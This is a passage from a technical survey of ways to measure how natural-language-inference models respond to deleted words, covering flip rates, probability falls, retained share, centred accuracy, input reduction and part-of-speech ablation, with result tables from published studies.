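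Together, the two figures also show how concentrated the flips are. If every deletion had an independent 8% chance of causing a flip, about 81% of pairs (1 − 0.92²⁰) would have at least one. In the example, only 55% do, with an average of nearly three flips each, and the other 45% don't flip under any deletion.

The share of pairs with a flip rises with sentence length, because a longer pair has more words to delete and any deletion may change the model's answer. The share is therefore a poor basis for comparing SNLI with ANLI, whose premises are whole passages. Other robustness tests have the same problem. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) rephrased each hypothesis in five ways without changing its meaning and counted a pair if at least one version changed the answer. For a large RoBERTa trained on MNLI, the share was 11.6% on MNLI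 and 15.0% on SNLI. Both figures would probably have been higher with twenty versions.

Arakelyan and colleagues counted only pairs that the model had labelled correctly before the rephrasing. Deletion tests should do the same when they treat flips as errors, since a flip from a wrong answer may be an improvement. The filter works less well on hard data, where some correct answers are presumably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. In the first ANLI round, RoBERTa labelled only 46.4% of the pairs correctly, and 35.0% of pairs had a flip.

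The twenty deletions from one pair share most of their words, so 2,000 deletions from 100 pairs carry much less information than 2,000 separate pairs would. Tongloy and colleagues therefore resampled whole pairs to estimate uncertainty. They also trained each model three times from different random starting points, and including that variation widened their intervals for flip rates from about ±2 points to about ±3, and in some cases ±5.

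### Measuring the fall in probability

A model can lose most of its confidence without changing its answer. To capture this, the tester takes the probability of the originally predicted label on the intact pair and subtracts its probability after the deletion:

dᵢⱼ = p(original answer | intact pair) − p(original answer | pair without word *j*)

The mean fall in probability is the fall averaged over all deletions. The fall for a single deleted word is the leave-one-out score used to explain predictions. This score can be negative, because some words count against the answer and deleting them raises its probability. These rises cancel part of the falls in the average, so the mean can be near zero even when individual deletions have large effects.

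Label flips and falls in probability can rank the same words differently. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.50. Deleting one word lowers this to 0.40, with the other two labels at 0.30 each, so the model still predicts entailment. Deleting a different word lowers it only to 0.45, but neutral rises to 0.47, so the prediction flips. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses flips for its deletion tests because it considers them more robust, but notes that they show only whether the predicted label changed, not the size of the change in probability.

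Falls in probability also depend on how a model computes its probabilities. In early versions of their paper, Tongloy and colleagues used a different formula to calculate their main model's probabilities, which made the average fall about 40% larger but barely changed the flip rates. Falls are therefore more useful for comparing words within one model than for comparing models.

Prompted models spread probability over their whole vocabulary, so a deletion might change the distribution without changing the answer, for example by shifting probability from "neutral" to "Neutral". For a similar case, *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* measures how far a deletion shifts the distribution over possible next words, but calls the deleted word a "pivot word" only if the most probable next word also changes and the change involves the word that the model had actually written.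 The equivalent in an NLI test is to compare only the three answer words.

### Separate error rates

None of these measures distinguishes a flip that should have happened from one that shouldn't have. To do that, the tester separates deletions that preserve the correct label from those that change it and computes an error rate for each group. In the first group, the error rate is the share of answers that flip, which measures over-sensitivity. In the second, it is the share of answers that don't match the new label. Most of these errors will usually be unchanged answers, which show under-sensitivity, but the model may also flip to the wrong label.

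The invented example shows why the rates should stay separate. Assume that the model labelled all 100 intact pairs correctly and that human readers sorted the 2,000 deletions as follows:

| Effect of the deletion | Deletions | Flips | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label preserved | 1,100 | 44 | 44 | 4% |
| Label changed | 100 | 66 | 40 | 40% |
| No readable sentence | 800 | 50 | Not scored | Not scored |

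Of the 40 errors in the middle row, 34 are answers that stayed the same and 6 are answers that changed to the wrong label. The model is right on 93% of all 1,200 readable deletions, but a model that never changed its answer would score 92%, because so few deletions change the label, and it would get all of those wrong.

NLI researchers have reported this split for other kinds of edit since 2018. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) swapped related words between premise and hypothesis. In one pair, the premise describes a girl hugging her brother on a footbridge, and the hypothesis describes a pair of siblings on a bridge. Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" changes the label from entailment to neutral. ESIM, a strong model at the time, correctly labelled 89.8% of the original pairs and 64.8% of the swapped ones. Its accuracy was 31.5% on swapped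 pairs whose correct label had changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* also found that prompted models lost less accuracy when edits to the hypothesis preserved the label than when they changed it.

A single robustness score can rank models in the wrong order. Rozanova and colleagues rated seven NLI models separately on robustness to changes that should not affect the answer and sensitivity to changes that should. In one of their two tests, two large RoBERTa models had the highest robustness and the lowest sensitivity, so counting only unwanted changes of answer would have ranked them first.

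Some errors can be identified without human labels. According to the table of expected labels, weakening the premise never turns an entailment into a contradiction or the reverse, so if the original answer was correct, a change from one to the other is always an error. Arakelyan and colleagues report a similar "strict" rate, which excludes changes from entailment or contradiction to neutral. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the strict rate was 8.4%, compared with 15.0% for all changes.

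### Measured rates for single words

Tongloy and colleagues give the most detailed figures for single-word deletion. They tested several small models on the same 1,000 e-SNLI test pairs, mainly to study the Born Transformer, an experimental design that optical or quantum hardware could run. For comparison, they also trained a conventional transformer of the same size, which reached 76.6% accuracy. In each test, they deleted one token and checked whether the answer changed. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls this measure "decision flip" when the deleted token is the one an explanation method ranks first.

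| How the tester chose the token | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| At random from the whole pair | 5–6% |
| Last token of the pair | 6–8% |
| At random from the hypothesis | 9–10% |
| Rarest content word in the hypothesis | 21–24% |
| Ranked first by integrated gradients | 31% |
| Ranked first by attention × gradient | 40% |
| Largest fall in probability after trying every token | 55% |

The top four rows give ranges over several trained models, and the other rows cover only the conventional transformer. Integrated gradients and attention × gradient both estimate a word's importance from the model's internal calculations, without deleting any words.

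Deleting a random token estimates the flip rate per deletion, which is about 5% for the conventional transformer. The last row is almost exactly the share of pairs that contain a decisive token. With 23 tokens in the median pair, a 5% rate means a little over one flip per pair, or about two in each pair that has any. Deleting a random hypothesis token changed the answer more often than deleting a random token from the whole pair, so premise tokens must have mattered less on average. This could be because hypotheses are shorter and each word carries more of the meaning, or because the models relied on cues in the hypothesis, and the flip rates fit either explanation.

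Accuracy does not reflect these differences. Tongloy and colleagues also trained a classifier that averages the word vectors of each sentence and ignores word order. Its accuracy was 77.8%, slightly better than the conventional transformer, but a random deletion changed its answer in 9% of pairs, and 61% of pairs had a decisive token. The corresponding figures for the Born Transformer were 77.5%, 6% and 53%.

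The average fall in probability also needs a random baseline. When Tongloy and colleagues deleted the one to five top-ranked words, the probability of the answer fell by an average of 0.32 in the conventional transformer and 0.45 in the Born Transformer. Deleting words in random order lowered it by 0.06 and 0.07 respectively, so part of the gap between the models arises because the Born Transformer's probabilities move more under any deletion.

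These figures have two major limitations. The models learned their word vectors from e-SNLI alone, with no pretraining, and are far less accurate than a fine-tuned BERT. Nobody determined the correct labels of the shortened pairs, either. When deleting a top-ranked word changes the model's answer, the new answer may be correct, so the 55% is not an error rate.

The closest figure for a pretrained model comes from Pham and colleagues, whose fine-tuned BERT scored 90.9% on e-SNLI. Deleting a single token lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points. Each lost correct answer is a changed prediction, so at least 4.9% of the deletions must have changed the prediction, which is similar to the rate for the small models. Replacing the deleted token with BERT's suggestions lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, about 4.9 points, so broken grammar probably wasn't the main cause. On MultiRC, a reading task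 whose inputs average about 299 tokens, deleting one token lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Pham and colleagues scored every answer against the original label, so some of the answers counted as errors on e-SNLI will be correct for the changed meaning.

Comparable figures for current large language models are hard to find, since the main recent test of such models on NLI removes whole classes of words. *iFlip* (2026), which uses a language model to rewrite a text repeatedly until its predicted label changes, offers some indirect evidence. On SNLI, telling the model which words were most important produced fewer label changes than other kinds of feedback did. This suggests that changing the most important words is often not enough to reverse an NLI answer, but we can't calculate a single-word flip rate from these results because the rewrites were not deletions.

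### Retained share

Studies that remove many words usually report accuracy instead of flips. Accuracies are awkward to compare between models, because a model that starts at 90% has more to lose than one that starts at 50%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore use the retained share, *R*, which is the percentage of a model's above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

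Here s_clean is the score on intact pairs, s_pert the score on perturbed pairs and *c* the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. An *R* of 100 means no loss, and 0 means that the model has fallen to chance. Their RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% after they removed every noun, so

R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

Dividing 72.8 by 87.8 gives 83%, but on that scale a model that guessed at random would appear to keep 38% of its performance. The formula for *R* also works for single deletions. Pham and colleagues' BERT fell from 90.9% to 86.0%, which gives an *R* of about 91.

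*R* becomes unstable when the clean score is close to chance. On MNLI, a one-point change in accuracy after the perturbation changes RoBERTa's *R* by about 2 points. The RoBERTa model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested on ANLI scored 45.5% on the unmodified third round, so the same change in accuracy there changes *R* by about 8 points.

*R* also does not reflect flips that cancel out. If a perturbation makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, *R* is 100 although twenty predictions changed. Because *R* uses the original labels, a high value after a large deletion may mean that the model still gives answers that the remaining words no longer support.

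### Centred accuracy

Perturbed input can also push a model toward one answer. With all nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52% on the intact pairs. Its accuracy also fell, giving an *R* of only 22%. The model lost accuracy partly because it no longer had the information it needed and partly because of a general bias toward one label. It might still score true entailments higher on "entailment" than other pairs, but not by enough to overcome the bias.

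*Centred accuracy* removes a constant preference of this kind. For each perturbation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis averaged the score of each answer word over all items, subtracted that average from the item's own score, and took the highest result as the prediction. The scores are log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are more probable. In this invented item, the model's raw answer is neutral:

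| Answer | Score for this item | Average over all items | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −1.6 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| Neutral | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Contradiction | −1.9 | −2.2 | +0.3 |

The model gives neutral a high score on nearly every item, and this item's neutral score is slightly below the average for that label. The item's entailment score is well above the entailment average, so the centred prediction is entailment. The calculation never uses the correct labels. With centred accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* rises from 22% to 49%, close to GPT-4o's 56%.

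The drift affected all five of the other models for which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had answer scores, though to very different degrees. These are the MNLI figures with nouns removed:

| Model | Items given the most common answer, intact → no nouns | Raw accuracy lost | Centred accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 63% → 96% | 31.9 points | 25.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 38% → 65% | 28.2 points | 20.9 points |
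| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% → 57% | 25.9 points | 20.4 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35% → 47% | 19.8 points | 17.4 points |
| OLMo 3 32B | 38% → 44% | 19.5 points | 17.5 points |

Centring doesn't always make the loss smaller. On the first round of ANLI, Qwen3.8-27B lost 32.3 points of raw accuracy and 32.8 of centred accuracy, so almost none of that loss was due to a constant preference.

Centring is appropriate for measuring how much information about the original label survives, but less so for judging whether the answers were reasonable. When all the nouns are deleted, a model may be right to move toward neutral, because many of the shortened pairs no longer support a definite answer. Centring would remove this shift as if it were a bias. It also requires a score for every answer, so Mistral Large 3's *R* of 36% comes from raw accuracy and may be too low.

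These measurements come from removing every noun, and a single deletion will normally cause much less drift. But even a small drift toward one label can distort a flip rate. If deletions push a model toward neutral, pairs it already labelled neutral will seem robust and the others will seem fragile. Breaking the flips down by original and new label will reveal this, even for models that return no probabilities.

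## Removing words one after another until the answer changes

Deleting one word at a time can miss under-sensitivity. Suppose the premise is "A tall man in a black shirt is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis is "A short man is wearing a white shirt." Deleting "short" leaves a contradiction about the shirt's color, and deleting "white" leaves one about the man's height, so a model should predict contradiction both times. Deleting both words leaves "A man is wearing a shirt", which the premise entails. A model that still predicts contradiction is under-sensitive, which neither single deletion would reveal.

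In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) kept deleting words as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The model often still gave the same answer when only one or two words were left.

### The input reduction algorithm

They named the procedure *input reduction*. On SNLI, they applied it to the hypothesis and left the premise intact:

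1. Run the model on the intact pair and record the predicted label.
2. Score the importance of each remaining word in the hypothesis.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model again.
4. If the predicted label is the same, return to step 2 with the shorter hypothesis. If it has changed, restore the last word and stop.

The procedure doesn't use the correct label. A word's importance is its leave-one-out score, which the algorithm recalculates at every step because the scores can shift sharply after a deletion. Recalculating them by trying each deletion takes up to 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 runs for an eight-word hypothesis. Feng and colleagues instead estimated the scores from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in a word's vector. This method scores every word in a single forward and backward pass, and they report that it chose the same words for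 removal as trying each deletion.

Always deleting the least important word doesn't necessarily give the shortest result. That deletion may change the label when deleting the second least important word would not have, and the algorithm would then stop too early. *Beam search* reduces this risk by trying several deletions at each step and carrying several shortened versions forward. For a hypothesis with *L* words left, Feng and colleagues set the number of candidates to

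max(1, min(5, L − 3))

The search considers four candidate words for removal from a seven-word hypothesis, three from a six-word one, and only the least important word when four or fewer words remain. It often finds several different shortened hypotheses of the same minimum length.

In one SNLI pair, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street" (the grammatical error is in the dataset). The model correctly predicted contradiction with a probability of 0.977, since only one of the dancers is a man. Input reduction removed six of the hypothesis's seven words, leaving only "dancing". The model still predicted contradiction, with a probability of 0.706, although the people in the premise are dancing.

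The model was BiMPM, a recurrent network that compares the two sentences from several perspectives. It labelled 85.7% of SNLI's validation pairs correctly, and the reduced hypotheses in that set averaged 1.50 words. The model's confidence on SNLI was only slightly lower overall after the reduction, although the algorithm checks only the predicted label and would have allowed a large drop.

### How people label the reduced hypotheses

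A shortened hypothesis may be meaningful, so Feng and colleagues tested whether people could still label the pairs. They took 200 SNLI pairs that the model had classified correctly and showed the original hypotheses to one group of crowd workers and the reduced ones to another. In a separate test, workers saw the original hypothesis and chose which of two shortened versions of equal length they preferred, one made by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random.

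| Correct label of the original | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |

The model's accuracy on these pairs is 100% before and after reduction because the researchers selected pairs it got right and the algorithm preserves its answers. People did much worse on the reduced entailments and somewhat worse on the reduced contradictions, and had no clear preference for the words the algorithm kept.

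Accuracy on neutral pairs barely changed, probably because people also choose neutral when they have too little information. A worker who can't tell what a one-word hypothesis claims may choose neutral, which counts as correct if the original pair was neutral and as an error if it was an entailment. This would also explain why accuracy on entailment fell below the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy on neutral also had less room to fall, since workers labelled only 55.4% of the original neutral pairs correctly.

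But if people had simply switched to neutral whenever they were unsure, accuracy on neutral pairs should have gone up. Some deletions presumably led people away from neutral. Removing the unsupported detail from a neutral hypothesis can leave a hypothesis that the premise entails, and a worker who notices this will choose entailment, which is marked wrong. The two effects may roughly cancel out. With 200 pairs spread over three labels, a difference of 2.7 points could also be due to chance.

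The 60.6% on contradiction is harder to square with the idea that the reduced hypotheses are nonsense. Feng and colleagues' other examples suggest a reason:

| Premise | Original hypothesis | Prediction | Reduced hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a black shirt is playing a guitar. | The man is wearing a blue shirt. | Contradiction | blue |
| A man in a white shirt has his mouth open and is adjusting dials. | A man is sleeping. | Contradiction | sleeping |
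| A tan dog jumping over a red and blue toy | A dog playing | Entailment | dog |
| Trucks racing | There are vehicles. | Entailment | are |
| Two female basketball teams watch suspenseful as the basketball nears the basket. | Two teams are following the movement of a basketball. | Entailment | (empty) |

"Blue" and "sleeping" are the words that made the original hypotheses false. A person who sees "sleeping" next to a man adjusting dials can reasonably choose contradiction, so the shortened hypothesis still contains the relevant evidence. The model's answer for "dog" is also defensible. "Are" and the empty hypothesis support no label, and "dancing" suggests the wrong one. The average length of 1.50 words therefore shows how little text the model needs to keep its answer, but some of these short hypotheses still justify that answer.

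### How much of the premise can go

Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, deleted words from the premise instead, using the decomposable attention model, which is older and smaller than BERT. They set a stricter condition than Feng and colleagues, counting a reduction only if the probability of the predicted label stayed the same or rose. For 20% of the SNLI test set, beam search could delete at least 78% of the premise words under this condition, or about eleven of the fourteen words in a premise of average length.

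In one example, the premise is "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis is "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy." The model gave entailment a probability of 86.4% on the intact pair and 91.9% when part of the premise was removed.

Much smaller reductions raised the model's confidence in most other pairs. Beam search found a shortened premise with higher confidence for about 96% of the SNLI pairs that the model labelled correctly, and for about 85% of those in MNLI. These percentages come from subtracting the pairs for which the search found nothing (3.4% of all SNLI pairs and 8.8% of all MNLI pairs) from the model's accuracy. They include even tiny rises in confidence after the removal of one irrelevant word, so they reveal little about how serious the problem is, and the 78% figure is more informative.

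That figure also includes some reasonable behaviour, because Welbl and colleagues pooled all three labels. Weakening the premise leaves a neutral pair neutral, so a model can justifiably become more confident in neutral as the premise gets shorter. They describe their condition as conservative because it allows confidence to stay level however much text is missing, but it is arguably too strict for neutral pairs.

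Beam search can miss reductions because it checks only a fraction of the possible subsets of words, and a fourteen-word premise has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them. It seems to miss few on short inputs. Welbl and colleagues could try every subset for SNLI sequences of up to twelve tokens, and this exhaustive search left 5.1% of pairs correctly labelled with no violation, compared with 5.4% for beam search. For longer inputs, they used formal verification, which can prove that no such reduction exists.

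### Repetitions on transformers and language models

BiMPM and the decomposable attention model predate BERT. Three later studies ran related tests on transformers, but none reports an average length to compare with the 1.50 words.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, ranked the words in one sentence of each pair by a similar gradient score and deleted the less important half all at once. RoBERTa kept its prediction for 72.7% of SNLI pairs and 69.4% of MNLI pairs. In a sample of texts shortened this way, drawn from several tasks, crowd workers judged 86% meaningless, compared with 8% of intact texts. This method deletes far fewer words than input reduction, but it doesn't search for deletions that preserve the answer.

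In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) applied input reduction to SNLI premises with a fine-tuned BERT. Only 2.7% of the reduced premises consisted entirely of stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") without beam search, and 5.2% with a beam of three. They then merged BERT with a small network designed to distort its gradients, which left 98% of its predictions on intact pairs unchanged. With the merged model, 33.9% of the reduced premises contained only stop words without beam search, and 43.3% with a beam of three. The words left by input reduction are enough to keep the prediction, but a different ranking can leave completely different words that are also enough. When a premise containing only stop words is enough, the model must be relying mostly on the hypothesis.

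To find shortcuts, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) applied a variant of input reduction to RoBERTa on 1,000 MNLI pairs in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*. They ranked the words once instead of after every step, and replaced words with a mask token instead of deleting them. The words left unmasked are useful evidence about why input reduction works.

Haraguchi and colleagues left large language models for future work, and no study seems to have since run input reduction on NLI with a current large language model. The closest results come from shortening prompts for other tasks. *Evil twins are not that evil*, a 2024 study of machine-generated prompts, also pruned ordinary text, deleting tokens as long as the language model's continuation stayed the same. More than 99.5% of the texts could lose at least one token, and they lost 23.8 tokens on average. *How Much Prompt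 Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples and removed an average of 65.3% of the characters without changing the content of the output. It could remove up to 87% for models with about 70 billion parameters, but only 48–55% for those with about 8 billion.

Neither result shows whether a current model would label "dancing" a contradiction. A prompt with worked examples may contain a lot of unnecessary text, whereas an eight-word hypothesis contains very little. A capable model might also treat a one-word hypothesis as incomplete and answer neutral. The test would take little compute, at least for models that return the probabilities needed to rank the words.

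### Overconfidence or a learned cue?

Feng and colleagues attribute their results mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability on complete sentences. The training data contains no fragments for which the right output is low confidence, so the model doesn't learn to lower its confidence on them. They compare reduced hypotheses to "rubbish examples" in image recognition, such as images of pure noise that a network may label confidently.

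In one of their reading-comprehension examples, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage describes the practice sites of two teams. The first word removed is "Broncos", which makes the question unanswerable. The model's confidence still stays near 0.9 through several more deletions, as the question shrinks to "Where did practice Super?" To test whether training for too long was the cause, they ran input reduction on versions of this model saved after every pass through the data. The early versions behaved much like the final one.

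Alternatively, the surviving word may be a cue the model learned from the dataset. For example, a model that has learned to link "sleeping" with contradiction can predict that label from the word alone. The model would then still be responding to evidence, but not the kind the task calls for.

The short length of the reduced hypotheses doesn't distinguish between the two, because input reduction searches for deletions that preserve the label. If a model assigned one of the three labels at random to every single-word hypothesis, the chance that at least one word of a seven-word hypothesis would get the original label would be 1 − (2/3)⁷, or about 94%. The algorithm can't try every word in isolation, because each earlier deletion must also preserve the label. But a search over several deletion orders has a good chance of ending on a very short hypothesis even if the model has learned no cues.

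If BiMPM's predictions on reduced hypotheses were random, a different model should agree with them only about a third of the time. Feng and colleagues gave 150 of these hypotheses, fifty per label, to the decomposable attention model, which made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. This suggests that the predictions reflect learned cues, or at least something that both models picked up from similar data.

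Haraguchi and colleagues tested the remaining words more directly. For each word or combination of words, they checked how often RoBERTa predicted the same label on ANLI pairs that contained it, and whether the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was lower on those pairs than on ANLI as a whole.

| Surviving words | Label | Correct when predicted on MNLI | Predicted on ANLI pairs with these words | Change in F1 on ANLI |
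|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | Contradiction | 99.3% | 80.3% | −9.0 |
| soon | Neutral | 100.0% | 64.1% | −6.5 |
| is, always | Neutral | 96.6% | 60.8% | −5.2 |
| not | Contradiction | 94.5% | 55.0% | −55.6 |

These words work as shortcuts. They are reliable on MNLI, but the model often uses them on ANLI too, where they lead to wrong answers. Most of the shortcuts the method found were in the hypothesis. But the table contains selected examples, and Haraguchi and colleagues don't report what share of the 1,000 reductions ended in a shortcut.

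Single-word cues probably can't explain every reduction. *HypoNLI* (2020) trained a classifier on single hypothesis words as features and got 60.2% accuracy on SNLI and 49.8% on matched MNLI. Both scores are far above chance, but the classifier still mislabels about 40% of SNLI pairs, even when it combines the individual words.

Other learned cues may partly explain these predictions. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of SNLI hypotheses with five or fewer tokens are entailments, so a model could predict entailment for "are", or for an empty hypothesis, from its length alone. Word overlap may also contribute. When Gupta and colleagues replaced one sentence with the single most important word from the other, RoBERTa predicted entailment for 83.7% of SNLI pairs and 80.4% of MNLI pairs.

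None of these cues explains the "dancing" example. The hypothesis is a single word that also appears in the premise. Its shortness and the overlap should both favour entailment, but the model predicted contradiction. It could have learned an association between "dancing" and the words of this premise. A hypothesis-only test can't rule this out. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) built versions of SNLI with simple patterns that are visible only to a model that reads both sentences. But overconfidence on a meaningless input explains the prediction at least as well.

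Gupta and colleagues also tried to correct RoBERTa's overconfidence on MNLI with three standard calibration methods, which bring a model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. All three improved calibration on ordinary pairs, but the share of answers that stayed the same after words were deleted, repeated or replaced fell only from 60.7% to between 59.2% and 60.3%. This counts against the idea that general overconfidence explains why the label stays the same. It is weaker evidence against Feng and colleagues' version of the idea, which concerns confidence on inputs unlike the training data. They had already argued that adjusting a model's overall confidence would not fix its confidence on particular fragments. One of the three methods, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by the same number, so it can't change which label scores highest.

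The two explanations are also compatible. When only "sleeping" is left, a learned cue can explain why the model predicts contradiction rather than another label, and overconfidence can explain why it gives that label a high probability.

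## Removing every noun, verb or function word

*Word-class ablation* removes every word of one part of speech, such as all the nouns, from both sentences, whereas input reduction removes the words that matter least to the model. Most pairs become unreadable without their nouns, so a model that needs to understand the sentences should do little better than guess. But when Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues removed the nouns from MNLI for *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), BERT still labelled about 70% of the pairs correctly.

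They used an automatic tagger to find each word's part of speech, and ran every ablation in three settings:

- **Corrupted test data:** The model trains on intact pairs and meets the gaps only at test time. This is the closest setting to single-word deletion.
- **Corrupted training data:** The model trains on pairs with the words missing, and the test pairs are intact.
- **Both:** The same words are missing in training and at test time, so the gaps no longer come as a surprise.

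One premise without its nouns reads "To be sure, not all are", and its hypothesis reads "Every single is a." BERT correctly predicted contradiction. That answer is defensible because "not all" and "every single" still conflict, even though the subject of the sentences is unclear. Another pair has the premise "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis "The of saving." BERT correctly predicted entailment, although nothing in the remaining words supports it. Both pairs come from a random sample of BERT's correct answers. Some of those answers must be luck, since guessing gets a third of pairs right.

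### BERT on MNLI and RoBERTa on ANLI

On intact pairs, BERT's accuracy was 83.7%. The table gives its accuracy after each ablation:

| Words removed | Test data only | Training data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 69.8% | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| Adverbs | 72.4% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| Verbs | 74.0% | 81.4% | 76.3% |
| Adjectives | 74.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |
| Determiners | 79.3% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Numerals | 81.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
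| Pronouns | 82.0% | 83.3% | 82.7% |
| Conjunctions | 82.8% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 52.9% | 71.1% | 61.3% |

BERT loses 13.9 points when nouns are removed only from the test pairs, and training on noun-free pairs recovers 3.6 of them. So roughly a quarter of the loss seems to come from the input being unfamiliar, and the rest from missing information. Talman and colleagues instead see the recovery as a sign that the model relies even more on artifacts when it trains on corrupted data, and their results fit both interpretations.

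BERT's pretraining helps explain the small losses in the training-only column. The model had already learned what nouns mean from its pretraining text, and it could still use that knowledge on intact test pairs. Training on the intact data and all eight single-class ablations together raised accuracy by 0.4 points, to 84.1%, though this gain could be due to chance.

Keeping only nouns and verbs hurts performance the most, but it also removes the most text. Based on the paper's word counts, it deletes about 57% of all words and punctuation marks, while removing the nouns deletes about 25%. Keeping only nouns and verbs also deletes "not" and "never", which the tagging scheme treats as adverbs, and "no", which it treats as a determiner.

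For ANLI, Talman and colleagues used the large RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on several NLI datasets. Removing nouns at test time lowered its accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first round, from 48.9% to 36.0% on the second and from 44.4% to 32.4% on the third, which is no better than guessing. Training without nouns also reduced accuracy far more than on MNLI; on the first round, it fell by 16.2 points. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI is the better test because fewer cues remain after the ablation.

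The comparison between ANLI and MNLI is not quite even, because the ablation removes about 28 nouns from each pair in ANLI's first round and about 8 from each MNLI pair. More of the other words also remain in ANLI's long passages, but a hypothesis about one detail of a passage may be impossible to check without the names.

Removing the conjunctions seemed to raise accuracy on ANLI's third round from 44.4% to 46.5%. Talman and colleagues suggest that removing minor words from a long passage makes the essential information easier to find. But they took the 44.4% from Nie and colleagues' paper, and when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the same model on the intact pairs in 2026, they got 45.5%. About half of the improvement may therefore come from a difference in set-up.

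### Other language tasks

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, extended the experiment to eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. They fine-tuned a base-size RoBERTa for every combination of task, word class and setting, 192 in all. These are the results when the words were missing only at test time:

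| Task | What the model judges | Intact | No nouns | No verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 87.9 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| RTE | Entailment or not | 70.0 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 92.6 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 91.3 | 72.6 | 86.0 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 88.7 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
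| SST-2 | Whether a review is positive | 94.6 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 90.1 | 56.1 | 85.5 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 64.1 | 17.8 | 4.3 |

STS-B and CoLA use correlation (multiplied by 100), where guessing scores about zero, while the other tasks use accuracy. A drop in one row is therefore not always comparable to a drop in another.

The collapse in performance on CoLA is mostly an effect of the scoring. Deleting the verb usually makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so a model that then classifies it as ungrammatical is right, but scoring against the original label counts this as an error.

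RTE is the more useful comparison for NLI because it poses almost the same problem as MNLI. Without nouns, RoBERTa scored only 53.8% on RTE, which has two labels, so its robustness on MNLI doesn't extend to every entailment dataset. One RTE result from 2022 was misleading. The model trained without nouns scored 47.3% on intact pairs, exactly the share of entailments in the test data, so it probably gave the same answer every time. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reached 62.9% when they repeated the run.

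A high score after an ablation can be legitimate, because the remaining words may still contain evidence that a careful reader would use. One SST-2 review without its nouns, "it proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding", is still clearly positive. Talman and colleagues found that a list of emotional words gave the right sentiment for 383 of the 761 noun-free reviews that RoBERTa labelled correctly. In MRPC, 76% of the noun-free pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly still had a word in one sentence and a paraphrase of it in the other.

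Neither the 2021 study nor the 2022 study reports how well people label the ablated pairs. Without that figure, it is hard to tell which answers the remaining words justify.

### Large language models in 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the ablations with eight large language models in November 2026. They first reran the older experiments, and their MNLI scores for BERT and RoBERTa were within 0.6 points of the published ones. They then compared systems by *R*, the share of above-chance performance that remains after ablation, using centred accuracy where a model's answer scores were available.

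Every system that answered directly, without reasoning first, kept much more on MNLI than on ANLI. With all nouns removed, these systems kept 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI, averaged over ANLI's three rounds. On MNLI, the fine-tuned RoBERTa kept the most, at 72%. OLMo 3 32B was the best prompted model there, at 70%, and Mistral Large 3, which could be scored only on its raw answers, kept the least. GPT-4o kept 56% on MNLI and 26% on ANLI, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% and 25%.

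The table gives *R* for three models whose weights are public, with MNLI first and ANLI second:

| Words removed | Qwen3.8-27B | OLMo 3 32B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 63% / 29% | 70% / 19% | 68% / 14% |
| Verbs | 74% / 60% | 79% / 49% | 76% / 50% |
| Adverbs | 74% / 82% | 77% / 83% | 74% / 84% |
| Adjectives | 78% / 70% | 82% / 72% | 80% / 64% |
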